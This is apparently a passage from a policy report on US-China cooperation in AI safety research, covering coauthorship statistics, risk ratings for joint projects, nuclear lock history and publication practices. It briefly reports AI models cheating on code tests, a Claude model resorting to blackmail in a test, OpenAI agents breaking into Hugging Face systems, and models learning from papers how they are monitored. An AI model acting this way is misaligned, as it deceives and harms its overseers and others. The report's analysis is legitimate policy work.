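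National shares allow a rough comparison without a network model. The best-known shares for safety research come from ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which covers about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022.

| Authors from | All safety articles | Most-cited tenth |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 40% | 58% |
| Europe | 19% | 15% |
| China | 12% | 20% |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. ETO also warns that some articles lack information about their authors' nationality, which could affect the Chinese figure.

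If American and Chinese authors mixed independently, the share of papers with both would be the product of the two shares:

0.40 × 0.12 = 0.048, or 4.8%

That is 1,440 of 30,000 papers. The ratio is the actual number of papers with authors in both countries divided by 1,440. If there were 900 such papers, or 3% of the total, the ratio would be 0.63, a shortfall of 37%. Chance alone would move the count by only about 75 papers either way, so the shortfall would be statistically significant.

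A ratio of about 0.6 would still be weak evidence of rivalry. The calculation assumes that each paper has a 40% chance of having American authors and an independent 12% chance of having Chinese authors. But most papers come from a single country, because people usually write with nearby colleagues, so nearly every pair of countries, including close allies, produces fewer joint papers than the calculation predicts. The same method predicts joint American and European authorship on 7.6% of papers. If the real figure were 4.6%, that ratio would also be about 0.6, and the shortfall with China would reflect an ordinary preference for colleagues at home.

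A better baseline leaves out the domestic papers. Assume that 6,000 of the 30,000 papers have authors from exactly two countries, with Americans on 3,000 of them and Chinese authors on 1,800. Counting each paper once for each of its two countries gives 12,000 places, of which 9,000 are not American. If the Americans found their partners at random among those 9,000 places, one in five would be Chinese, which gives 600 papers. The same calculation from the Chinese side gives 529, because 10,200 places are not Chinese. Network models like the one Gallo and colleagues used avoid this mismatch by fitting all countries at once.

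| Baseline | Expected | Observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 1,440 | 900 | 0.63 |
| International papers, from the American side | 600 | 900 | 1.5 |
| International papers, from the Chinese side | 529 | 900 | 1.7 |

These 900 papers are far fewer than expected by one standard and far more by the others. The divergence that Gallo and colleagues found is therefore more informative than a simple product of shares, because their baseline already excludes domestic papers.

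The simple product is also sensitive to gaps in the data. ETO leaves out articles without an English title or abstract, and nearly all of these presumably have only Chinese authors. Adding 3,000 of them would raise the Chinese total from 3,600 to 6,600 and the expected number of joint papers from 1,440 to 2,400. The ratio would fall from 0.63 to 0.38 even though collaboration had not changed. The baseline for international papers would stay the same.

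Comparisons with independent mixing can also mislead when one country dominates the dataset. If 90% of papers had American authors, independent mixing would put an American co-author on 90% of Chinese papers. Chinese researchers would fall short of that rate even if they collaborated unusually often.

### Counting Chinese frontier safety papers

Any measure of exchange between the two countries also depends on how much safety research China produces. Concordia AI, a research organisation in Beijing, announced the 2026 edition of its main report on this research in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, on 14 July. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), Concordia counted 57 Chinese frontier safety papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* puts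 the same increase at roughly 60%.

If these are simple totals for single months, the exact percentage means little. Even with random variation alone, the two numbers are compatible with a true increase of anywhere from about 4% to 140%, and conference deadlines also bunch papers into certain months. The longer trend is much clearer. Concordia's earlier report, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), reported an average of 6 papers a month over seven months of 2023 and nearly 15 a month over the next six.

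That 2024 edition included preprints and published papers with a "substantial contribution from Chinese authors", but only if they dealt with large models or with AI models for scientific research. This left out many safety papers on smaller models, including much interpretability work. If the 2026 edition follows similar rules, its monthly totals are not comparable with ETO's much broader count. There is no good American equivalent either. Labenz guesses that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred such papers a month, which is too wide a range to calculate a Chinese share.

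The 2026 report lists 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, up from 11 groups in 2024. In the 2024 edition, a group qualified if one of its researchers was among the last two or three authors, usually the senior ones, on at least three papers. With a fixed threshold like this, the list will get longer as total output grows, even if the field is no less concentrated. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* attributes roughly one in ten papers in the database to a single institution, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, which also builds its own models. A foreign partner could reach a good part of the field through that laboratory and a few universities.

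The monthly totals count purely Chinese papers together with those that have foreign co-authors, so they can't show whether cross-border work is growing. For example, if 9 of the 36 papers in June 2025 and 9 of the 57 in April 2026 had American co-authors, the joint share would have fallen from 25% to 16% even as the total grew. The selection rule can also obscure where the work took place. Concordia's 2024 list of Chinese groups included ByteDance researchers who had done their safety work in the United States, so their papers are Chinese by company but American by address.

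### Measuring contact before starting a collaboration

Concordia's database and the list of conference papers used to count the safety share are both public, so an organiser can measure joint authorship in safety research directly, mostly by looking up where the authors work. It helps to decide first how to classify Hong Kong, authors who hold two posts, and laboratories such as Microsoft Research Asia, which an American company runs in China.

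A single month is too small a sample. If 10 of 57 papers had American co-authors, the underlying rate could be from about 10% to 29%. A full year at the current pace would yield more than 600 papers and narrow the range to about six percentage points. The count should include other pairs of countries, such as the United States and Britain, so that a general preference for colleagues at home isn't mistaken for political distance. Any ratio or z-score should appear with the raw number of joint papers, because the two can move in opposite directions.

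Citations are worth counting separately in each direction and by topic. If Chinese papers on testing for deception regularly cite American ones but researchers in the two countries rarely write papers together, results are already crossing the border through open publication. An exchange would then add most by covering what papers leave out, for example by having both teams run the same test side by side. If neither side cites the other, researchers may not know the other side's work exists, and translated summaries or a shared reading list would be a cheaper first step than an exchange.

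The universities, fellowship programmes and safety hubs that host visiting researchers are the practical source of data on movement. They know how many visitors they accepted from the other country, how long those visitors stayed and how many had to cancel. Cancellations are particularly useful to record because cancelled visits don't show up in papers or citations.

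## Choosing research that rival states can share

After establishing what is already public and what already crosses the border, an organiser has to choose a subject. Bucknall and colleagues offer the fullest guide, judging four areas of safety research against the four risks of cooperating with a rival. They expect rivals to find it easier to work on verification mechanisms and shared protocols than on infrastructure or evaluations, though they don't advise against trying the harder two.

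### The four risks

Two of the risks concern capability and are easy to confuse. Suppose the leading state scores 100 on some measure of AI capability and its rival scores 80. A joint project that adds 10 points to both leaves the gap unchanged but puts more powerful systems into the world. A project that adds 10 points only to the rival halves the gap. Governments tend to worry about the gap, while people who fear advanced AI worry more about the overall level of capability. Bucknall and colleagues note that advancing dangerous capabilities everywhere can be a reason to drop the research, even if no rival is involved.

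Joint research could also expose sensitive information about something other than AI. For example, to estimate how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's power grid, researchers need to know the grid's weak points, and a joint study could reveal them to a rival.

The last risk is that a partner uses the project to do harm, for example by inserting a backdoor (a hidden way to control or fool a system) or misusing computers the other side provided for the research.

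Universities already check foreign partners against sanctions lists and look for military links. Those checks mostly concern the partner and the general field. Few cover the features of a particular technology, a gap that Bucknall and colleagues wanted to fill.

### How the four areas compare

Their ratings are judgements, not measurements.

| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Advances a rival's capabilities | Exposes sensitive information | Gives a partner a chance to do harm |
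|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification mechanisms are methods for confirming a claim about an AI system or the resources behind it. For example, a verifier with access to a model and a dataset might confirm that the developer trained the model on that dataset, whereas working out what data the developer used would be an investigation. Verification rarely makes a model better because it only confirms what someone has already claimed. An exception is formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a system meets a specification and could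 uncover properties its developers didn't know about. Partners can avoid such discoveries by agreeing beforehand which claims to check, much as the Open Skies Treaty allowed observation flights only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

Verification is riskier when it involves hardware. Designing a monitoring device may require detailed knowledge of a chip, and inspectors who visit a data centre to count chips will also see its security systems. A partner could build in a backdoor that lets it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the technology in the open and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw.

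Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident, criteria for judging companies' safety frameworks, or standards for protecting a model's weights (its trained parameters). Joint reviews of the scientific literature also count as protocols. The ratings are low because the partners write down what they already know. Some manipulation is still possible. World Trade Organization rules require countries to use international standards in place of domestic ones. Bucknall and colleagues argue that this has given China cover to make foreign companies follow telecommunications standards that Chinese companies had pushed through and benefited from, though they consider such cases exceptions.

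Infrastructure ranges from testing software to computer clusters for safety experiments. The problem is that it has many uses, and a cluster that can run large safety experiments can also train a harmful model. Sharing makes misuse easier to notice, because the other partners can see what is running. Testing software such as Britain's Inspect exposes very little, while a cluster built on a country's existing facilities may expose a lot.

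Evaluations test what a model can do. Research on them is difficult to share because the techniques testers need to draw out a model's full abilities also improve its ordinary performance. Telling models to "think step by step" considerably improved their results on many tasks, and developers later wrote the instruction into the standing instructions of some reasoning models. Tests for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons also require specialist knowledge that states guard, while tests for bias or false statements do not.

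The two easier areas are easier mostly because the partners can restrict the work to facts that both already have. Infrastructure and evaluations usually create something new that a partner can take and use for other purposes. The difference is fairly small, though. Verification scores only half a step better than evaluations on three of the risks, and the same on the chance to do harm. No area scores worse than moderate on any risk, but some individual projects probably would.

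### How safety research improves capability

The capability risks are the hardest to judge from a project's title, because safety research improves capability in several ways. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, improves it directly. People compare pairs of answers, developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and the main model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. The procedure works whatever the raters prefer. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank, points out that a developer could use it to instil the values of freedom and equality or the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party.

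A test can also become training material. For example, if a test has 200 practice computers for a model to break into and automatically records each success, a developer could let the model attempt every task many times and train it on the attempts that worked. Bucknall and colleagues expect tests to contribute little to the overall capability frontier compared with dedicated capability research. That is plausible for leading developers, who can write such tests themselves. A developer that is behind, or has no experts in the field being tested, might gain more.

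Interpretability research has less predictable effects. RAND reports that discoveries about how models work internally have inspired more efficient designs in a few cases. Such designs help developers with few advanced chips, including Chinese companies under American export controls, but don't make models safer.

Safety methods can also encourage riskier use. RAND compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which may lead people to drive faster. Suppose a military uses an AI agent for 1,000 tasks a year and the agent fails on 1% of them, or 10 tasks. A shared safety method cuts the failure rate to 0.4%, but the military, now more confident, uses the agent for 4,000 tasks a year, and it fails on 16. Because the failure rate fell by a factor of 2.5, sharing the method reduces the number of failures only if use grows by less than that factor. The failures may also become more serious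 if the military gives the agent more important work.

One reply to these worries is that China's researchers will find most of the same results anyway. RAND partly accepts this but thinks a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. It therefore helps to estimate how soon the rival would reach the same result. If the rival is two months away, withholding the result protects a two-month lead but also leaves the rival's systems less safe during that time.

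### Turning the risks into a procedure

An organiser should begin by writing down exactly what each side will contribute, what it will receive, and which people, machines and models it will have access to. "Joint work on evaluations" is too vague for a reviewer to judge, so the plan should give details, such as that two teams will each put 100 questions to three open-weight models and compare the scores.

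The next step is to ask four questions about the plan. When an answer stops a project, it is usually because the result itself would be dangerous. If the danger comes from how the partners have arranged the work, they can often rearrange it.

| Question | Answers the partners can usually repair | Answers that usually stop the project |
|---|---|---|
| Would the result help someone build a more capable model? | Only a side finding would, and the project can do without it | The method itself raises performance and isn't yet public |
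| Would one side gain much more? | One side has to catch up on published work | One side hands over unpublished know-how that the other couldn't soon develop |
| What must each side reveal? | Incidental details, such as the layout of a data centre | The secret is the subject of the research |
| What could a dishonest partner do? | Plant a flaw that outsiders have a good chance of finding | Take something irretrievable, such as the weights of a private model |

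People from each side should answer separately before they compare answers. At least one of them should work on making models more capable, because safety researchers may not recognise a commercially valuable trick. After every repair, the partners need to answer all the questions again, because a repair can create a new problem. They should also check whether the reduced project would still make anyone safer.

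### First example: verifying the computing power of a training run

Suppose a university team in each country proposes to design a meter for data centres. The meter would record how much computation a training run uses and report it to the other state, which could then check compliance with an agreed limit.

The capability questions are easy to answer here because the meter only counts operations and neither side needs to contribute unpublished training methods. Bucknall and colleagues use almost the same example to show why verification does well on these questions.

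Exposure needs more thought because the meter's reading can reveal how efficiently a developer uses its chips. At full speed, the cluster of 10,000 chips from the first section would perform about 7.8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. If the meter reports 3.1 × 10^25, a rival that knows the number of chips and the length of the run can calculate that the developer achieved 40% of full speed. That percentage reflects engineering skill, and companies have good reason to keep it private.

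The partners can fix this by having the meter report only whether the run exceeded the limit. If the limit is 10^26, a reading of "below" reveals nothing about this cluster, which couldn't have reached the limit even at full speed. For a cluster twice the size, the same reading reveals only that it achieved less than 64% of full speed.

The meter itself could also contain a backdoor. Publishing the design and rewarding people who find flaws in it deals with mistakes in the plans, but a factory could still build something different. To check for this, each side could pick some finished meters at random and take them apart. If 10 of 100 meters have been altered and inspectors open 20, they have about a 90% chance of finding at least one, provided they can recognise the change. If only one meter has been altered, the chance is 20%. Random inspection therefore works well against widespread cheating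 but would probably miss a single altered device at the one site that matters. Inspectors would also need to return to check for later tampering.

A meter designed around one company's unreleased chip would require that company to reveal the chip's design, which would probably stop the project. Bucknall and colleagues point to proposals for devices that work independently of the chip's specification, and the teams could test these on an ordinary university cluster instead of a company's data centre. A meter also can't detect training runs at undeclared sites, so the two states would need other checks, such as tracing chip shipments. The project is worth doing, but its organisers shouldn't promise that it will verify a treaty on its own.

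### Second example: a shared test for help with biological weapons

Suppose the same universities want to write a shared test of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Biologists from both countries would write the questions and correct answers, and both teams would use the most effective techniques they know to get the models to answer.

This plan would expose too much sensitive knowledge. A good set of questions shows which steps experts consider difficult, and the answers explain how to get past them. The test consists of this knowledge, so removing it would leave nothing to share. Anyone trying to build a dangerous model could also use the test to measure their progress, and the techniques for drawing out answers could improve a rival's models in unrelated subjects.

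A reduced version could still work. Each country writes and keeps its own questions, and the two teams agree only on how many questions to ask, how many attempts to allow, who grades the answers and how to report the results. They then exchange scores. This turns a project on evaluations into one on protocols, the area with the lowest risks.

When each country uses its own test questions, the scores are not directly comparable, because one country's questions may be harder. Both teams can run their tests on the same open-weight models to help them compare the results.

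| Model | Score on country A's test | Score on country B's test |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model 1 | 20% | 35% |
| Open-weight model 2 | 30% | 50% |
| Open-weight model 3 | 45% | 70% |
| Country A's private model | 40% | Not tested |

In this invented example, both tests rank the open-weight models in the same order, and country A's private model falls between models 2 and 3. Country B can infer from its own results that the private model would probably score between 50% and 70% on country B's test, without seeing any of country A's questions or having access to the model. But three reference models are too few to rely on, and country B has to trust the score that country A reports. The teams should also keep the scores private, because criminals could use a published ranking to choose which free model to download.

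A more ambitious solution would place one country's questions and the other's model inside a secure computing environment that releases only the final score. Early demonstrations suggest that such an environment can keep test data private. But both states would have to trust that its hardware and software contain no hidden backdoors, so research on verification would have to come first. Joint tests on less sensitive subjects, which governments have already run, are a safer place to start.

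### Permissive action links

The permissive action link, a nuclear safety device, is the best-known case of a state helping a rival with a safety technology. The earliest links were simple combination locks. Some blocked the cavity that the nuclear material had to travel through, and others interrupted a circuit or prevented access to the control panel.

The United States developed locks for nuclear weapons mainly for its own purposes. It had stationed weapons in allied countries, where a rogue officer, a host government or an invading Soviet army might take control of them. President Kennedy decided in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (6 June 1962) to buy locks for all the weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them.

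Accounts differ on when the United States shared the technology. Bucknall and colleagues put it in the early 1960s, citing *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose account covers 1961 to 1963. John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, described the locks in a public speech in December 1962. Another widely repeated version dates the American offer to 1971. That September the two countries signed an agreement on preventing accidental nuclear war, and the introduction to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) mentions unauthorised action as a possible cause. The later date may come from this agreement, or there may have been two separate offers. The earlier date seems better supported. The Soviet Union received an explanation and basic designs at that time and later built similar locks,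 but it is hard to tell how much these owed to the American explanation.

RAND argues that earlier contact between experts was an important reason why sharing with the Soviet Union succeeded, and that a lack of such contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan. The timing of McNaughton's speech makes this doubtful for the Soviet case. He gave it two months after the Cuban missile crisis and only six months after Kennedy had ordered the locks for NATO. The simplicity of the device is a better explanation, because an engineer can understand a combination lock from a speech without knowing or trusting the speaker.

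RAND's argument fits the later cases better. When China asked for help in the early 1990s, the Clinton administration refused because it believed the information would reveal too much about the design of American weapons. By then the locks were complicated electronic systems deep inside the weapon, which made them much harder to share than earlier locks. This suggests that AI researchers should consider sharing a safety method while it is still simple and separate from the rest of the system. With Pakistan, American officials also worried that better control would encourage the country to keep its weapons at higher readiness, which is known as the seatbelt effect. Pakistani officials feared that American locks might contain a hidden switch for disabling the weapons.

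The United States helped France in a more limited way in the early 1970s. French scientists described their designs, and American scientists told them when they were on the wrong track. AI researchers could review a rival's safety plan in the same way without revealing their own. Their answers would still give away some information, though. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one option from about a million, so reviewers should limit how many questions they answer.

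The history also shows that sharing a technology does not ensure its use. In 1981, almost 20 years after Kennedy's order, about half of America's own nuclear weapons still had only mechanical locks, and the Navy did not finish fitting modern ones until the mid-1990s. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear safety, said that until 1977 the Air Force set the code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force has denied ever using such a code to enable a missile.

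The comparison with AI fails in some important ways. A method that makes an AI agent follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. Nuclear weapons belonged to a few governments that could order their forces to install the locks. AI models belong to companies, and anyone can download an open-weight model and try to remove its safeguards. Engineers understood how a lock could fail, but researchers often can't tell whether a safety method has changed a model's aims or only its behaviour during tests, so a state that receives such a method has less reason to rely on it.

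### Weaknesses of the framework

Bucknall and colleagues rate only risks and leave the benefits for later research, so their ratings favour projects that achieve little. Protocols do best largely because the partners share nothing new, and two governments could run a risk-free project by agreeing on a definition that neither intends to use. However, protocols can change what people do even when they contain no new knowledge. If both countries define an AI incident in the same way, for example, each can learn from the other's reports. RAND adds that the United States could learn from China's practical experience with incident reporting, since all three Chinese regulations on AI that existed in early 2025 required some form of it. The research priorities that scientists drew up in Singapore in 2025 come closer to accounting for benefits, since they start from work that competitors have a common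 interest in.

The four areas are also broad. Verification includes both watermarks for AI-generated images and devices inside data centres. Infrastructure includes free testing software and an international computing cluster. Projects within an area often differ more than the areas themselves do, so a rating for "infrastructure" is a poor guide to either the software or the cluster. Bucknall and colleagues partly address this by discussing narrower topics. They expect that rivals could evaluate systems for monitoring and controlling AI without the risks of testing the models directly, although they place that work under infrastructure. Their four questions are still useful for assessing a single project.

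A larger gap is that the four areas don't include alignment training or interpretability, which together account for nearly half of the safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences since 2019. Leaving them out of a formal exchange may do little harm, since researchers in both countries can already read the papers. But the framework therefore gives little guidance on the research where safety and capability are hardest to separate.

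Had American researchers asked the four questions before publishing reinforcement learning from human feedback, they would have found that it made models more useful, and the procedure above would have required them to stop. Yet developers everywhere now use the method to make models refuse dangerous requests. The procedure may therefore be too strict, although the method also arguably helped turn language models into popular products and so intensified the race to build stronger ones. This is a reason to weigh a capability gain against the protection a project offers, and to stop a project over such a gain only when it is large and the rival couldn't soon get it elsewhere.

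The ratings also reflect a Western point of view, since all the paper's authors work at institutions in Europe or North America. A Chinese panel might worry more about inspections that revealed how many advanced chips China has, and might rate verification as riskier than evaluations. The two are only half a step apart on most risks, so a small change in judgement would reverse their order. An organiser should therefore ask each side for its own ratings and look first at projects that both consider low-risk.

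RAND's advice also differs from theirs on verification. It suggests that the United States may do best to avoid technical cooperation and stick to risk management, red lines and incident reporting. That would prevent most leaks and is probably right for a first meeting between people who don't know each other. But red lines are worth much less if neither side can verify compliance. Two governments that followed this advice might agree on what size of training run should cause alarm, but they would have to rely on their intelligence services to find out whether the other had carried one out.

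## Deciding what to publish and what to withhold

The easiest way to share a safety result with a rival state is to publish it. A team in Shanghai can read a paper from London on the day it appears, without a partner, a contract or a visa. Published research also usually raises fewer export-control problems than a private exchange. It reaches the rival's developers, including companies whose government would never let them join a formal exchange, and they can check the result themselves without having to trust the researchers who produced it.

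The drawback of publishing is that authors can't choose their readers or take a result back. A developer in doubt can wait and publish later, but in the meantime other teams spend time and computing power rediscovering the result, and other developers release models without the protection it offers.

### Good and bad reasons for withholding

The case for withholding is strongest for dual-use results, such as a working method for getting past a model's safeguards, which helps attackers at least until developers fix the weakness. Other results mainly help competitors. If a company finds a way to stop coding models from cheating on the tests that check their code, the models become both more honest and more useful. The company might withhold the method to avoid speeding up AI development or to keep its customers. Outsiders can't tell which reason applies, and the company's own staff may disagree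 about it.

Publishing a test can also ruin it, because developers train models on text from the internet. Suppose a model can answer 30% of a test's 200 questions. If 50 of the questions leak into its training data and it memorises the answers, it will get those 50 right plus 30% of the other 150, or 95 in total. Its score rises to 47.5% although its ability hasn't changed. When a test of behaviour leaks, the model may look safer than it is, because it has learned the right response to the test and little else. Cadena 3's *Google DeepMind inaugura un instituto para ampliar el debate* describes a proposal by Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chairman, for an American-led standards body that would eventually write undisclosed tests, so that developers couldn't tailor their models to them.

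A related worry is that models will learn from published research how developers monitor them. When Anthropic tested an early version of Claude 4 in 2025, the model sometimes brought up details from fictional scenarios in an experiment the company had published. Safety papers can evidently influence later models, though this doesn't show that any model has used one to avoid detection. Authors can add a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that marks a document for exclusion from training. This works only if developers comply, and it doesn't cover every article or post about the paper. Keeping a monitoring system secret also prevents outsiders from finding its faults, as was the case with Anthropic's system until METR saw the withheld examples.

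Other reasons for withholding research are self-interested. A company that publishes an embarrassing test result gets bad headlines that a competitor can avoid by never running the test. Anthropic got such headlines in 2025 after reporting that Claude had resorted to blackmail in a test. Evidence of danger can also prompt regulation or help people suing the company. A company might also keep a safety method secret, hoping that a new law will require something similar, which it could then provide before its competitors.

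The most common reason for not publishing a result is probably that writing papers takes time. If a study takes a team two months and writing it up takes one more, the team can finish six studies a year without publishing but only four if it publishes them all. An organiser can reduce the work of publishing, for example by accepting two-page notes or paying for an editor. A grant is much less likely to persuade a company to publish a result it finds embarrassing.

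### Practice at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

The most specific evidence concerns Google DeepMind. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) relays an April 2025 Financial Times report that the company had imposed a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals before publication. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers also said the company had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's.

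Seven inside sources are fairly strong evidence that these rules existed in 2025, though the rules may have changed since. The evidence is weaker for safety research, because the report covered AI research in general.

The evidence on OpenAI comes mainly from first-hand accounts, each limited to what one person saw. Calvin French-Owen, a former engineer there, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished, and that it dealt more with practical risks, such as abuse and bioweapons, than with theoretical ones, such as models seeking power. A current OpenAI researcher replied in an online discussion that the company published most of its work on existential risk but did little of it. Another participant described pushback at OpenAI against publishing such work.

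A better-sourced report concerns OpenAI's economic research. Wired reported, based on four sources, that the company had become more guarded about unfavourable results and that at least two employees had left in frustration (Landymore, *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*). The chief strategy officer then told staff in a memo that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish research on hard subjects. A former policy researcher has described similar pressure not to publish problems without solutions. If safety teams face this pressure too, it harms cross-border work, because foreign developers need to hear about problems before anyone has solved them.

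The evidence about Anthropic's internal rules is the weakest. Researchers there have said informally that they are mostly free to publish and that teams weigh a result's usefulness against the effort of writing it up, but outsiders cannot easily check this. METR's reviews are better evidence of what the company withholds.

The main changes reported in 2026 concern what outsiders may publish about AI companies. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI took a similar position days later. Yet both companies were still seeking strict control on 5 October, according to two anonymous sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve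 reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over the full text. These replies are the firmest evidence, and they confirm that both companies keep some control.

Evaluators may also censor themselves. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They stood by their findings, but told Reuters that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. Because they admitted this publicly, it is stronger evidence than an anonymous complaint.

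Former employees are one of the few sources on what companies withhold, but some British DeepMind contracts ban employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. In November 2026 Google said it had stopped applying the ban to new employees after they leave, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. An executive also told staff that Google wouldn't enforce the clause against people who leave, though existing contracts still contain it.

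### Choices between publication and secrecy

Delaying publication makes sense if something useful will happen in the meantime, such as developers fixing a weakness, and the delay should have an end date. The harm from a delay depends on how fast other developers are catching up. American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months but now lead by only 4 to 6, according to testimony quoted in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. If a foreign developer matches a model after five months, it gets a safety method under a six-month embargo a month after first needing it.

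Publishing a test's method without its questions protects the test, but other researchers then can't reproduce the score. One compromise is to publish some of the questions, such as 50 out of 200. If a later model scores 100% on the public questions and 30% on the private ones, it has probably memorised the public ones.

Companies can also share results with one another instead of publishing them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that very few details of how it works are public, so outsiders can't judge how much the members share. The forum has no Chinese members, so it does little for research between rival states unless its members later publish what they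 have learned.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models and published the findings. They gave each other access to versions with fewer safeguards, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*. Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of questions when they were unsure, while OpenAI's answered far more often but made up more facts. Anthropic soon withdrew OpenAI's access, alleging a breach of its terms of service, although staff at both companies wanted more joint testing. A similar arrangement could suit developers in rival states, because it makes the findings public while limiting model access to the two companies involved.

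Releasing a result only to governments is most useful for research that could help people make weapons, because officials can prepare defences without informing criminals. But academics can't check the work, and a government may use it for attack as well as defence. The rival state also learns nothing unless officials decide to pass it on.

Testing software is easier to share, because its developers can publish the program and keep the dangerous questions private. A Chinese laboratory can download Britain's Inspect, add its own questions and run them on its own models without telling anyone the results. The developers have to maintain the software, and any error in it will affect every laboratory that uses it.

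### Why competition law deters sharing

Private sharing between companies raises a legal problem that publication mostly avoids. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a central US competition law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually condemn, without examining their effects, agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. A company that publishes a paper on its own initiative hasn't made an agreement with a competitor.

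Felstead thinks most safety collaborations, such as testing each other's models or exchanging incident reports, would probably pass the rule of reason. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* makes a similar distinction. Exchanging information about vulnerabilities and defences resembles sharing cybersecurity threat information, which American agencies endorsed in 2014. Discussing release dates, training budgets or the pace of development is riskier.

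Agreeing to withhold research can carry more legal risk than agreeing to share it. Felstead examines a proposal for developers to pause work on dangerous models and stop publishing related research. A developer that did this on its own would face little legal risk, but a contract between developers to do the same might count as an illegal restriction of output.

Companies worry even about sharing that is probably legal, because a mistake would be expensive. Both the government and private plaintiffs can sue, and private plaintiffs can win three times their losses, so a collaboration that cost customers $100 million could cost the companies $300 million. Companies that register a joint research venture under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act can limit this to $100 million. But the act guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason only to ventures with a contract,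 and researchers who have just found an urgent flaw probably won't have one.

Official advice often takes months. The DOJ and FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration in December 2024, and in February 2026 they asked for public comments on possible new ones, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). A new lawsuit accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow progress, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

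It is harder to tell how much this fear has reduced sharing. Just Security calls it a central factor, citing companies' public appeals and employees' off-the-record remarks, but the article was written by people who helped develop the kind of legislation it recommends. It quotes Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director, who testified that members had cautiously discussed how to identify distillation but not how to counter it. Yet Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) mentions an earlier Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already working together against Chinese copying. Companies also have commercial reasons not to help each other, and they can use the law as an excuse.

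The main proposed remedy is a bill that members of both parties introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026. It would protect companies that share information about certain risks or help each other address them, including biological weapons, loss of human control, and theft by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. It would also protect companies that coordinate to delay a model's release, if they notify the Justice Department first. They would have to prove they acted in good faith and only to address those risks. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists nine co-sponsors in the House but no action since the bill's introduction.

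American officials seem more open to guidance than to an exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", meaning large companies could use it to keep out competitors. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, and several would welcome guidance. Agencies can issue guidance faster than Congress can pass a law, and guidance is easier to correct, but it wouldn't stop private lawsuits.

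None of this would do much to help an American company work with a Chinese developer. The Sherman Act also covers trade with foreign nations, and China has its own competition law. The bill's supporters want American companies to cooperate with each other, partly to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. Companies in rival states will usually find it easier to publish, or to work through universities that don't compete with them.

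### Open-weight models as research material

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by studying open-weight models. Someone who uses a private model over the internet normally sees only its answers. With the weights, a researcher can probe the model's internal state, change that state to see what happens, or retrain the model and test it again. The maker can't withdraw access or replace the model with a new version halfway through the study. Teams in Boston and Beijing can download the same file, run the same experiment and compare results.

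Developers of open-weight models often keep the training data private, so researchers may see that a model behaves badly without being able to trace the cause. The best open-weight models also trail the best private ones. Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap in cyber capabilities at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months in 2025, according to Just Security. A danger that appears only in the most capable models may therefore not show up in an open-weight one until months later.

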